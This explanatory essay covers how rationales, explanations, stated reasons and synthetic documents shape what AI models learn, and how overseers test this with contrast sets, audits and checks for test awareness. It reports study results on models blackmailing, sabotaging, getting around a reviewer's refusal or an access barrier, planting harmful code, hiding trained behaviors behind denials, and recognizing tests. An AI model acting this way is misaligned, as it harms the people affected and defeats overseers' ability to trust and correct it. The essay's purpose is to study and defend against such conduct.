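A rationale may not be the actual reason for a judgment. An annotator might prefer an answer because it sounds confident, then highlight something that seems a more respectable reason. In Zaidan and colleagues' main dataset, by design, the annotator already knew each review's label when looking for phrases to support it. Those marks still raised accuracy by several points. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) found that computer-generated marks helped as much as human ones. So a mark can be useful without recording how anyone reached a judgment, as long as it points to real evidence.

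Annotators may even help by giving better reasons than the ones they acted on. Suppose an annotator prefers the longer of two correct answers but cites accuracy. A method that relies on the stated reason would teach the model to ignore length, which is what the overseer wants. The label is still biased, though, and if the longer answer is wrong, the model gets both a wrong label and a false reason for it.

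Marks can also reveal the label by accident. The annotators for E-SNLI had different instructions about what to mark depending on the label. After Carton and colleagues trained BERT on the marked text, it labeled nearly 100% of examples correctly from that text alone, probably because the pattern of marks revealed the label. A model can't use that clue on new text, which has no marks.

### Evidence that nobody can highlight

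A highlight shows which words matter, but not which property of those words matters. An annotator might highlight "1648" because it is the right year, but it is also a number, a precise detail and a string of four digits. A model that learns to reward precise dates would fit the highlight as well as one that learns to reward correct dates, until someone rejects an answer that says "1658". Highlights therefore work best with contrasting examples, which can separate two properties of the same words.

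Some features can't be marked by highlighting particular words. Length and tone belong to the whole answer, and if an answer fails to mention a dangerous side effect, there is nothing to highlight. In one E-SNLI pair, the first sentence says that a big dog catches a ball on his nose, and the second says that a big dog is sitting down while trying to catch a ball. The second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, because the first doesn't mention whether the dog is sitting. Highlighting words in the first sentence can't convey that omission, but an annotator explained in one sentence that nothing indicates the dog is sitting down.

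## Stating the reason in words

An overseer can also say in a sentence which of two good features matters more when they conflict, something a highlight can't show. A model can encounter such sentences as targets to predict, as statements among its training examples, as parts of the answers it imitates, or in documents it reads before it sees any examples.

### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways for a teacher to use words. The teacher can give an instruction, telling the learner which action to take, or a description, telling the learner how valuable a feature is. In the paper's task, a guide advises tourists picking mushrooms. Each mushroom is green (worth +2), red (0) or blue (−2), and also spotted (+1), solid (0) or striped (−1). Its value is the sum of these two numbers.

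The guide can see the three mushrooms in a tourist's first patch but doesn't know what later patches contain. After an instruction such as "take the red spotted one", the tourist picks that mushroom wherever it grows and picks at random elsewhere. After a description, the tourist usually picks the mushroom that looks best on that feature alone. For a trip to $H$ patches, the average value of a piece of advice $u$ is

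$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{H}\Bigr)\,U_{\text{future}}(u) ,$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected value of the tourist's pick in the first patch, and $U_{\text{future}}$ is the average over all 84 possible patches.

Suppose the first patch has a red spotted mushroom (+1), a red striped one (−1) and a blue solid one (−2). The table shows how much someone following each of four pieces of advice would earn per patch in this model.

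| Guide's advice | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches | 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the red spotted one" | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 |

The instruction is best for a single patch, but only a third of all patches contain a red spotted mushroom. The advice about green doesn't help in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it is the best advice for a long trip because 64 of the 84 patches have at least one. When Sumers and colleagues averaged over all possible first patches, they also found that instructions did better on short trips and descriptions did better on longer ones.

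Approving an answer is close to giving an instruction for a single case, since the approval covers one output for one prompt. A description such as "Accuracy matters and length doesn't" can also apply to prompts that nobody has rated, which are most of the prompts a deployed model answers. But the model may not be able to tell which answers are accurate.

Sumers and colleagues also had 99 people act as guides for 28 tourists each. All but three used both kinds of advice, favoring instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. A learner can use this habit to infer how widely the guide meant the advice to apply. With these people's advice, a literal learner would have earned 0.79 per future patch, while one that inferred both the guide's values and the trip length the guide had in mind would have earned 0.94. A learner that assumed a fixed trip length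 would have earned 0.83 if it assumed one patch and 0.91 if it assumed four. These results favor pedagogical inference more than Milli and Dragan's, where the literal robot did at least as well with real people.

### Explanations that an agent has to predict

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether words can determine which of several perfectly correlated features an agent learns. The agent moved around a room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. In training, a single object was unique in color, shape and texture. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

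Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by color. Other agents got the same rewards but also learned to predict explanations that always referred to just one of the features. These agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, whether it was color, shape or texture. Eye contact apparently doesn't show an infant whether a lesson is about color or shape, but explanations that named the feature were enough to guide these agents' choices.

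Each agent had a memory network that fed both the part that chose actions and a part that wrote the explanation. To predict an explanation about shape, the network had to keep track of which object had the unique shape, and the part that chose actions could then use that information. Supplying the explanations as input didn't help, probably because an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. An agent that learns by predicting explanations also doesn't need them after training.

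The explanations had to fit what the agent was doing. Those that described objects in the room but ignored the agent's behavior helped much less, and random explanations from other rooms didn't help at all. So the benefit didn't come simply from having more text to predict.

In a harder task, the feature that determined the reward changed from one episode to the next. The agent had three trials in which it could change an object's color, shape or texture and see whether choosing that object earned a reward. It then had to choose correctly in a fourth trial. Only agents that predicted explanations learned to run these experiments.

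The agents started with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions of similar phrases. A program wrote the explanations, so they were always accurate. The test with correlated features had only three runs per condition. Hase and Bansal found no benefit from explanations as prediction targets in language tasks, perhaps because their model, unlike these agents, was pretrained.

### Statements that contradict the demonstrations

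In *Tell, Don't Show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested an early version of this idea on language models. They trained Llama 2 7B on conversations in which an assistant refused medical questions about body parts but gave advice about broken objects. The training data also included statements about other body parts and objects, such as "Bots should always be ready to give answers about toes." The conversations suggest that the model should refuse a question about a broken toe, but the statement suggests that it should answer.

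Meinke and Evans measured how far the statements shifted the log-odds of starting an answer with "Sure" rather than "Sorry", compared with a model trained only on the demonstrations. The average shift in the intended direction was 0.58. They equate this with raising the chance of answering from 1% to 3%, though a shift of 0.58 alone would raise it from 1% to about 1.8%, and in either case the model would still nearly always refuse.

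In a second experiment, models wrote short profiles of teachers. The examples showed mostly male teachers in Europe and mostly female teachers in Africa, or the reverse, and statements contradicted this pattern for particular countries. The shift was 0.31 for a GPT-3 model with 0.4 billion parameters and only slightly larger, at 0.52, for one with 175 billion, more than 400 times as many. Llama 2 7B was an exception, with a shift of 1.46.

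Word association can't fully explain these results. The effect weakened but mostly persisted when the test named a country's capital instead of the country, and when the statements used words like "women" while the profiles used "female". These experiments show that a statement can change how a model generalizes, but the models tested are now several generations old.

### Answers that include reasons

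Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* tests reasons on a much larger scale. In its main experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured how often it took misaligned actions in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests described earlier. The average rate before this training was 22%.

The first training data closely resembled the test. A model generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude responded to them, and an AI judge removed the responses in which Claude took the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced the rate of misaligned actions only to 15%, although every transcript showed the right choice.

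For the next version, the researchers had Claude write its responses with a system prompt, which they removed before training. The best prompt described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, admits uncertainty, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. Training on these responses, after the same filtering, reduced misaligned actions to about 3%. Increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens reduced the rate to about 1%.

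Two published excerpts illustrate the difference. In the one written without the added prompt, an AI that inspects boats weighs its goals at length, then briefly rules out sabotaging a competitor. In the one written with the prompt, an AI explains that changing performance data would be falsification, then decides to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. These reasons appear in the visible response. Extended thinking, the private reasoning a model can do before it answers, was off in all these datasets.

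The researchers then tried data that looked much less like the test. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. For instance, a security architect at a power company asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and discusses how to combine fast responses with human oversight. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

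To write this dataset, Claude generated scenarios from sections of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and drafted and improved the user's message. It then answered under an added system prompt and rewrote the answer using the relevant section of the constitution. The table includes two versions of the dataset, each without one of the rewriting steps.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
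|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good choices | about 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with the best added prompt | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Larger set with an added prompt | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, user's message not rewritten | not stated | 2% |
| Difficult advice, answer not rewritten | not stated | 19% |

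The model trained on difficult advice also did best on the overall measure of misbehavior in an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. In a shorter version of the post, Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. Because Anthropic changed many parts of its training over that period, the improvement doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

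### What else differed between the datasets

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison between 15% and 3% is their best evidence, because the scenarios were of the same kind and both datasets were filtered for good choices. They also got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the results.

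But besides asking for reasons, the added prompt named specific values, including openness and deference to humans, which could change what Claude did as well as how it explained itself. In the second excerpt, Claude explains why falsification is wrong and finds a legitimate way to raise its concern. That action alone could teach a model to look for legitimate options. The responses may also have differed in length and tone, and the 8,000-transcript check doesn't control for either.

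The context of a response also matters. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on well-behaved responses reduced misaligned actions more when the responses followed a prompt urging the AI to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. The reasons in the responses can't explain this extra reduction. The model may instead have learned to behave well even when the prompt pushed it to do otherwise.

The difficult-advice dataset differed from the test-like scenarios in almost every respect, including who faced the dilemma, the topics, and an extra round of rewriting, so we can't credit its efficiency to the reasons alone. The version without the final rewrite also contained answers to requests for ethical advice, which Claude wrote under a prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. Most of those answers presumably gave reasons, yet the rate was still 19%. Either the quality of the reasons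 matters a great deal, or the rewrite improved something else, such as the advice itself.

A small experiment in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) also suggests that adding reasons doesn't always help. A model trained on answers to questions about values scored 0.776, and adding a short rationale to each answer lowered the score to 0.759. The rationales came from a small Llama model and only had to lead to the expected answer.

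An overseer could isolate the effect of reasons by keeping the advice and length of each answer fixed and varying only the explanation. In one version, blackmail is wrong because it violates someone's privacy and coerces them. In another, it is wrong because the AI would probably get caught. A third has neutral filler in place of a reason. When there is no risk of discovery, only the first reason still applies. If models learn from the stated reason, a model trained on the version about getting caught should therefore blackmail more often in those situations than one trained on the version about coercion.

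Models can also improve broadly without reasons written by an overseer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Conversations that tested these traits made up 5% of its reinforcement learning. The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other alignment and health tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

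When the researchers limited the new data to health conversations, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, it cheated less on impossible coding tasks. However, each training conversation had its own criteria for a good response and involved conflicting values or uncertain facts. The rewards may therefore have favored well-reasoned answers, even though no one had written that reasoning for the model to imitate.

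### Teaching the reasons through documents

An overseer can also explain the reasons before showing any examples. In synthetic document training, a model learns from generated texts that resemble pretraining material, such as articles, blog posts and stories. Researchers often call this midtraining when it happens between pretraining and training on conversations and tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned about AI in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a random name instead of "Claude".

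Researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, followed by a small set of ordinary conversations. With a large collection of both documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar tests. A narrator can describe a character's motives as well as its actions, so stories are another way to give reasons. The researchers also tried to show good "mental health" in the stories, such as staying calm in a difficult conversation. They acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked.

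Models trained on the same documents rewritten as questions and answers recalled the constitution less well and made up more details. The researchers suggest that a model learns facts mostly from documents in pretraining, while unfamiliar facts in an assistant's answers may teach it that the assistant invents things.

Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test, so they hadn't simply memorized it. But models still gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", even after training on good conversations. The improvement from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behavior.

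Apparent authority may not make documents more effective. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested documents that implant facts and found that mentioning real institutions, fictional ones or none made little difference. Consistency between documents and clear support for the intended fact mattered more than realism. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models learned to discount one source, but only after training had shown that its statements were unreliable.

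### Reciting traits before acting on them

Google DeepMind combined documents with example conversations to give Gemini 3 Flash a set of positive traits. The documents were Reddit threads, emails, research papers and other texts written as if Gemini already had these traits. The conversations then showed Gemini acting on them, mostly when giving difficult advice.

The researchers tested the models in four kinds of situation that differed from the training data:

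- A simulated therapy client tried to get the model to validate delusions.
- An agent with tools faced performance pressure to break its constraints.
- An agent faced a conflict with its goal or a threat to its autonomy.
- An AI auditor spent five turns trying to make the model violate one of the traits, changing its strategy as it went.

Example conversations improved results on all four tests, with gains that ranged from mild to significant. The documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the gain from the conversations. The team also tested whether the models could recall the traits, with questions such as "What are three important values?" The documents improved recall much more than the conversations did. However, early versions that could list the traits didn't reliably show them in conversation. Recall is therefore a poor substitute for a test of behavior, even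 though the two were correlated in Anthropic's experiments.

The team worked for weeks before the documents had any benefit, and early attempts often damaged the model's abilities. The team thinks it helped to start from a model that had only been pretrained, because it had not yet learned conversational skills that the documents could erase. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) found that training a finished model on documents makes its preferences less coherent. The researchers avoided this by training the base model on the documents and then transferring the resulting changes to the finished model. Jose and Stastny trained an instruction-tuned model on their documents about acceptable reward hacking, which may partly explain why the documents failed to prevent misalignment.

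The DeepMind team also planned each document around three questions: which trait it should convey, how the trait would appear, and why Gemini's action demonstrated it. The most successful list of traits explained how to weigh them against each other and when not to follow them. Without such guidance, traits appeared in the generated documents in situations where they didn't belong. The team didn't test these choices separately, so it's unclear which were necessary.

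### When the effect of documents fades

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported much weaker results. OpenAI trained one version of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that chose a good action over a harmful one, and a second version on 230,000 documents in which AIs chose the harmful action. A third version had no extra documents. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

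On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good documents scored highest and the one trained on harmful documents scored lowest, as expected. On more realistic conversations, these two models mostly had similar scores, and both did at least as well as the model trained without documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on harmful documents behaved better than the one trained on good documents. In tests with agents, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

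The documents explained why the AI had avoided the other option, so a lack of reasons doesn't explain this result. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misbehavior of either kind may make the subject more salient to a model, which could help it learn from later training. The blackmail test was an exception. Both kinds of documents substantially improved behavior there, and the good documents worked better. Anthropic found its large effect in the same type of scenario.

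| | Documents | Later training | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs | Ordinary conversations, and in some runs reinforcement learning against harmful behavior | Blackmail, sabotage, framing, questions about values | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| Google DeepMind | Texts about Gemini's traits and the reasons for its actions | Conversations that showed the traits, mixed with ordinary ones | Delusions, agents under pressure, five-turn audits | Improvement on most tests |
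| OpenAI | Fictional AIs in situations where they could misbehave | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training | Multiple-choice questions, conversations, agents | Clear effect near the documents, little elsewhere |

The documents from Anthropic and Google DeepMind largely described the model itself, by name, while OpenAI's were about other AIs. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded behavior that matched its documents, and DeepMind's conversations demonstrated such behavior, whereas OpenAI's later training was unrelated to its documents. Either difference could explain why the effect lasted in the Anthropic and DeepMind studies but faded in OpenAI's. None of the three studies varied these factors separately.

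### Stated motives and contrary examples

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether documents can teach a model which feature of its examples matters. The models assigned trading crews to voyages in an invented world. The two possible motives were to follow a charter, which picks crews by their qualifications and how few recent voyages they have had, and to choose the cheapest crews. The researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other, then on general instructions and 8,192 example assignments. In every example, the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both motives.

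The stated motive determined how the models generalized from identical examples. When the motives conflicted, the model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the assistant acted on the opposite motive. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the other chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before. The other 98% of examples fit either motive, so only those 164 indicated which one to act on, and they outweighed the documents. An overseer who can write correct disagreement cases could therefore get more from a few of them than from many documents, but a few careless examples could also undo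 the documents' effect.

The documents were less effective at teaching rules that the examples never used. The examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. These gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, so part of the documents' effect came from the demonstrations they contained. In a second setting, which used an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as they trained on examples of the other rules.

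The effect also depended on the type of later training. In a separate experiment with a 26-billion-parameter model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned from fixed examples, but by 8 points when it was trained with reinforcement learning and did not reason before answering. When the model could reason first, it often considered ideas from the charter, and sometimes quoted it, but still chose the cheapest crew. Most conditions in the study had only one training run, so the percentages are uncertain. The researchers also note that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

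## Checking which feature the model learned

Baines and colleagues' charter-trained model kept endorsing the charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following it. An overseer who only asked the model about its motives would have missed the change, but disagreement cases, where two features call for different behavior, revealed it. An overseer can build such cases for each pair of features on the list, keep them out of training, and test the trained model on them.

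### Reading a two-by-two table

In a hypothetical test, an overseer wants to know whether a reward model approves answers because they are correct or because they are long. The overseer collects 1,200 new answers, 300 for each combination of correct or incorrect and long or short, and counts the approvals in each group.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 294 of 300 approved (98%) | 213 of 300 approved (71%) |
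| Wrong | 84 of 300 approved (28%) | 6 of 300 approved (2%) |

Correctness and length agree on long correct answers and short wrong ones, and the model gets 98% of these right. When the two features disagree, the model approves 213 short correct answers and rejects 216 long wrong ones, so it follows correctness 71.5% of the time.

In the table, correctness raises the approval rate by about 70 percentage points at either length, and length raises it by about 26 points whether or not the answer is correct. The model has mostly learned the intended feature but still gives length a lot of weight. With 300 answers per cell, the 71% and 28% each have a margin of error of about five points, so chance can't explain the effect of length.

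It is better to score the two kinds of disagreement case separately. A model that learned "approve if correct or long" approves both short correct answers and long wrong ones, while a model that learned "approve if correct and long" rejects both. Each would get a combined score of 50%, but they need opposite kinds of extra training examples. A model that approves everything also scores 50%, and it differs from the first model only on short wrong answers, which the first model rejects.

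When there are several spurious features, testing them one at a time against the intended feature can miss a problem. One rule in the opening example approved an answer if at least two of "correct", "long" and "confident" held. Suppose the overseer tests length against correctness using answers that are confident when correct and unconfident when wrong, then tests confidence against correctness using answers that are long when correct and short when wrong. This rule passes both tests perfectly, yet it approves every long, confident, wrong answer. The overseer can avoid this by varying the other features at random within each test and adding cases in which all the spurious features oppose the intended one.

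An overseer who makes test cases by editing existing answers should keep the originals and all their edits out of training. Otherwise the model may have learned the verdict on a nearly identical answer.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the overseer retrains the model, and it now rejects all 300 long wrong answers. If its true failure rate on such answers is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. For $n$ tests,

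$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} ,$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No failures in $n$ tests therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. Getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests. A single failure in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Test cases can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 cases are 30 questions, each reworded ten times, and the model handles all ten versions of a question alike, the overseer has only 30 independent tests and a bound of nearly 10%.

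The bound also fails if the overseer uses the test to choose a model. A model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 test cases. If an overseer trains 20 such models and their errors are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The overseer should test the chosen model again on new cases.

Even a properly computed bound covers only cases like those tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes two tests with very different results. In the first, models faced extremely hard hacking challenges and could cheat by attacking a neighboring system that was off-limits. At maximum reasoning effort, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test involved only two planted systems, so it is limited evidence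 about other tasks.

A bound from the first test would have been badly wrong for the second, in which AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

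Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given its coding agent, Codex, with Astra completing the last turn of each. An automated monitor flagged 34 of these, or 0.063%, for serious misbehavior such as deleting data without permission. A random sample of 300 of the same tasks would have had an 83% chance of containing none of the 34.

### Contrast sets

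The best-known tests of this kind in language processing are contrast sets. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built them for ten existing datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They credit the idea to a much older practice in linguistics of comparing words that differ in a single sound. Experts on each dataset made small changes to examples from its test set, usually reversing the right answer. For instance, a caption about two similar dogs facing each other is true of one photograph but becomes false if "two" is changed to "three".

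The experts made these changes without looking at any model's answers, to avoid tailoring the test to one model. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took roughly a week of work. Edits for sentence parsing took about 15 minutes each.

Gardner and colleagues then tested models trained only on the original data. Besides accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model got the original and every edited version right. When an edit reverses the correct answer, a model that gives the same answer to both versions gets one right, so on such pairs its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

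| Task | Original test | Contrast examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Whether a sentence is true of two pictures | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
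| What a prepositional phrase refers to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The first two columns for the arithmetic task give a score for overlap with the right answer instead of plain accuracy.

The last row, which is the most revealing, tests pairs of sentences. In "they demanded talks with US commanders", the final phrase belongs to "talks", but in "they demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". Choosing between the two words at random would get both sentences right 25% of the time, but the parser did so only 17.3% of the time. It apparently had a fixed preference for one word and made little use of the rest of the phrase. Yet the same type of parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark.

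Difficulty alone doesn't explain the model's lower scores on the edited examples. On four of the datasets, the researchers answered a sample themselves, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points. On film reviews, their score fell by 0.4 points and the model's fell by 9.6.

These were fine-tuned models from around 2020, so the figures don't describe current ones. *Brittlebench* (2026) tests newer models in the opposite way, by changing a prompt's wording without changing the right answer. Typos and odd spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested, while paraphrases did little harm and sometimes helped. GPT-5 had the largest drops, but the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. Current models can therefore still react to features that shouldn't matter. An overseer needs contrast sets to find out whether they also overlook small changes that should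 matter.

Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can show that a model has learned the wrong rule but can't confirm that it has learned the right one, because nobody can label every possible variation of an example.

### Why explanations are weaker evidence

Asking the model why it gave an answer takes much less work than building disagreement cases, but the same training also shaped its reply. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviors such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country. At first the models often admitted to these behaviors when asked. The researchers then trained them to reveal nothing when asked questions designed to extract confessions. The models confessed far less often but still showed the behaviors. A model could therefore give an honest-sounding denial whichever feature it had learned.

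Attribution methods try to avoid this problem by calculating which parts of the input influenced the model's output, often showing the result as a heatmap. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods can expose a shortcut by training two models whose reasoning was known. Each model looked at a grid of colored shapes and answered questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?"

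The two models had the same architecture but different training images. For the first model, the researchers added red squares on the wrong side of the circle, so it had to take position into account. In the second model's images, every red square was on the correct side, so it could answer by counting all of them.

The shortcut model was 100% accurate on images like its own training data. Its accuracy fell to 49% on the other model's images, where the shortcut fails, and to 8% on questions that combined two positions, such as "left of the blue circle and above the green triangle". It still correctly answered every question that didn't involve position. The disagreement cases exposed the shortcut and showed that the model ignored the part of the question about position.

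The attribution methods did much worse. Belsare and colleagues measured the share of each heatmap's weight that fell on the objects that determine the answer. MultiViz scored about 0.44 for both models, and MultiSHAP scored higher for the shortcut model (0.689) than for the other model (0.616). MultiSHAP highlighted every object with the right color and shape, including those in the wrong place. The shortcut model's own images contain no such decoys, which may explain part of the difference. DIME spread its weight so widely that some fell on the right objects even when the model was using the shortcut.

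Two other methods each give a single score for how much a model combines the image with the question. The score should rise as questions involve more positions, at least for the model that reasons correctly, but it fell with both methods. One of the methods, EMAP, also attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to combining image and question, even though that model was only matching words to objects.

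The study used one fairly old architecture and artificial images, so other methods may do better on other models. Even with better methods, a heatmap, like an annotator's highlight on "1648", can show that the model used the date but not whether its output depends on the date being right. If the overseer trained the model with a penalty on its input gradients, a clean gradient map afterwards mostly shows that the penalty worked.

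### Searching for features that nobody listed

Disagreement tests only cover features on the overseer's list. To find others, an overseer can audit the model, which means investigating it without knowing in advance what is wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for practicing audits from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

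| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a steering method meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus records of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many generated openings that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many generated prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
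| Chat, plus many generated texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The last three tools take the model out of its usual role or constrain how it starts an answer. A second model generates a wide range of prompts for them. When the auditor had to write the prompts itself, these tools were no better than chat alone. In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced the technique of having the model write the user's message, in work on a model with a hidden objective.

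Access to a model's internal activations helped only sometimes. Half of the models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. For document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions, tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For conversation-trained models, the rate barely changed.

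The best tool also worked mostly on document-trained models, where it found the behavior in over 80% of runs. That is discouraging for an overseer who trains on demonstrations, because unwanted features learned from demonstrations seem harder to find. Ten guesses is also generous, although stronger auditors than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

The auditor could find behaviors that show up in almost any conversation by chatting, but some behaviors appear only in certain situations. For example, it identified a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in 41 when it could read the automated test conversations. Once an auditor finds a suspicious feature, the overseer can add it to the list and build disagreement cases for it.

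### Tests that resemble the training

A model can pass a test because its training covered nearly the same cases, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did on the blackmail test.

One precaution is to write some of the tests after training. OpenAI did this for two tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. In the first, an automated reviewer had just refused to let the model run a command. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the model ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Neither model had trained on these tests, so Astra's improvement is some evidence that it generalized. But its training also taught it how to behave in work environments more broadly, so tests written afterward may still resemble what it was trained on.

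An overseer can check which feature the model learned by testing it at several distances from the training data. In the example of the long, confident answers, the nearest test would use new history questions, a more distant one would use medical questions, and the most distant would use computer code or another language. If failures rise steadily with distance, the good results close to training probably don't reflect the intended feature. Once the overseer uses a test's failures to write more training examples, that test is no longer distant from the training data.

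### Models that recognize a test

Whether a model is being tested is itself a feature the model can learn. A model that behaves well only during tests gets the same test results as one that always behaves well. To tell them apart, the overseer has to observe the model in use or build tests it doesn't recognize as tests.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use to 12 models and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each company's series, the newest model did best, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall.

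These figures measure what models can do when asked, but models may not otherwise consider whether a transcript looks like real use. The public transcripts may also differ from a company's actual traffic. The model that wrote each transcript was a confounding factor. All the models rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a careless choice of transcripts can change the ranking.

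Models also produce unprompted reasoning about whether they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that seeing little misbehavior was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

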